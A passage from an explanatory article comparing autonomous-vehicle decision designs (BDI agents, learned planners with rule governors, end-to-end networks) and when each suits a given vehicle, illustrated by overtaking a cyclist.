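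In simulation, this planner lowered the highest risks to pedestrians and cyclists. A BDI agent with the single belief "gap sufficient" would treat the two paths as equally good, so it could not choose between them as the planner does. But an engineer can prove that a BDI agent overtakes only under stated conditions. A proof that the planner stays within its maximum acceptable risk would mean little if its risk estimates were wrong.

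### When to choose each design

A BDI agent with learned perception makes sense when the car has few distinct decisions to make and someone needs proof that it follows particular rules. Examples include a car joining a platoon and a shuttle on a fixed route that must stop for school buses. The case is weaker for a robotaxi that drives throughout a city, because its programmers would have to anticipate far more situations.

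For a robotaxi company with a good learned planner, a governor is the more practical choice, as long as the planner's output includes objects and road features that rules can refer to. If the rules never conflict, a simple rule checker like Aurora's may be enough. A BDI governor is worthwhile when the car must sometimes break one rule to follow another, wait for an answer from a person, or explain why it rejected a path.

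Adding learning to the agent is reasonable when several plans are equally safe and lawful but differ in how well they work. Designers should let the agent generate new plans only if the car can wait while they are checked. The same limit applies to language models, which are better suited to passengers' requests and slow, unusual situations than to sudden ones.

Values belong in the motion planner when they determine how much room to leave or how far to slow down, and the designers have good estimates of risk. An end-to-end network is most suitable where good driving is easy to demonstrate but hard to describe, as with the puddle. Its designers must be willing to rely on testing, because they can't point to the rule the car follows.

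A designer can also divide one manoeuvre between two methods. The agent could decide whether to overtake a cyclist and, if so, give the planner a minimum gap of 1.5 metres, or 2 metres on a wet road. The planner would then choose the exact path by comparing the risks to everyone nearby. This works only if the planner treats the minimum gap as a limit and reports when no path meets it, so that the agent can go back to following the cyclist.
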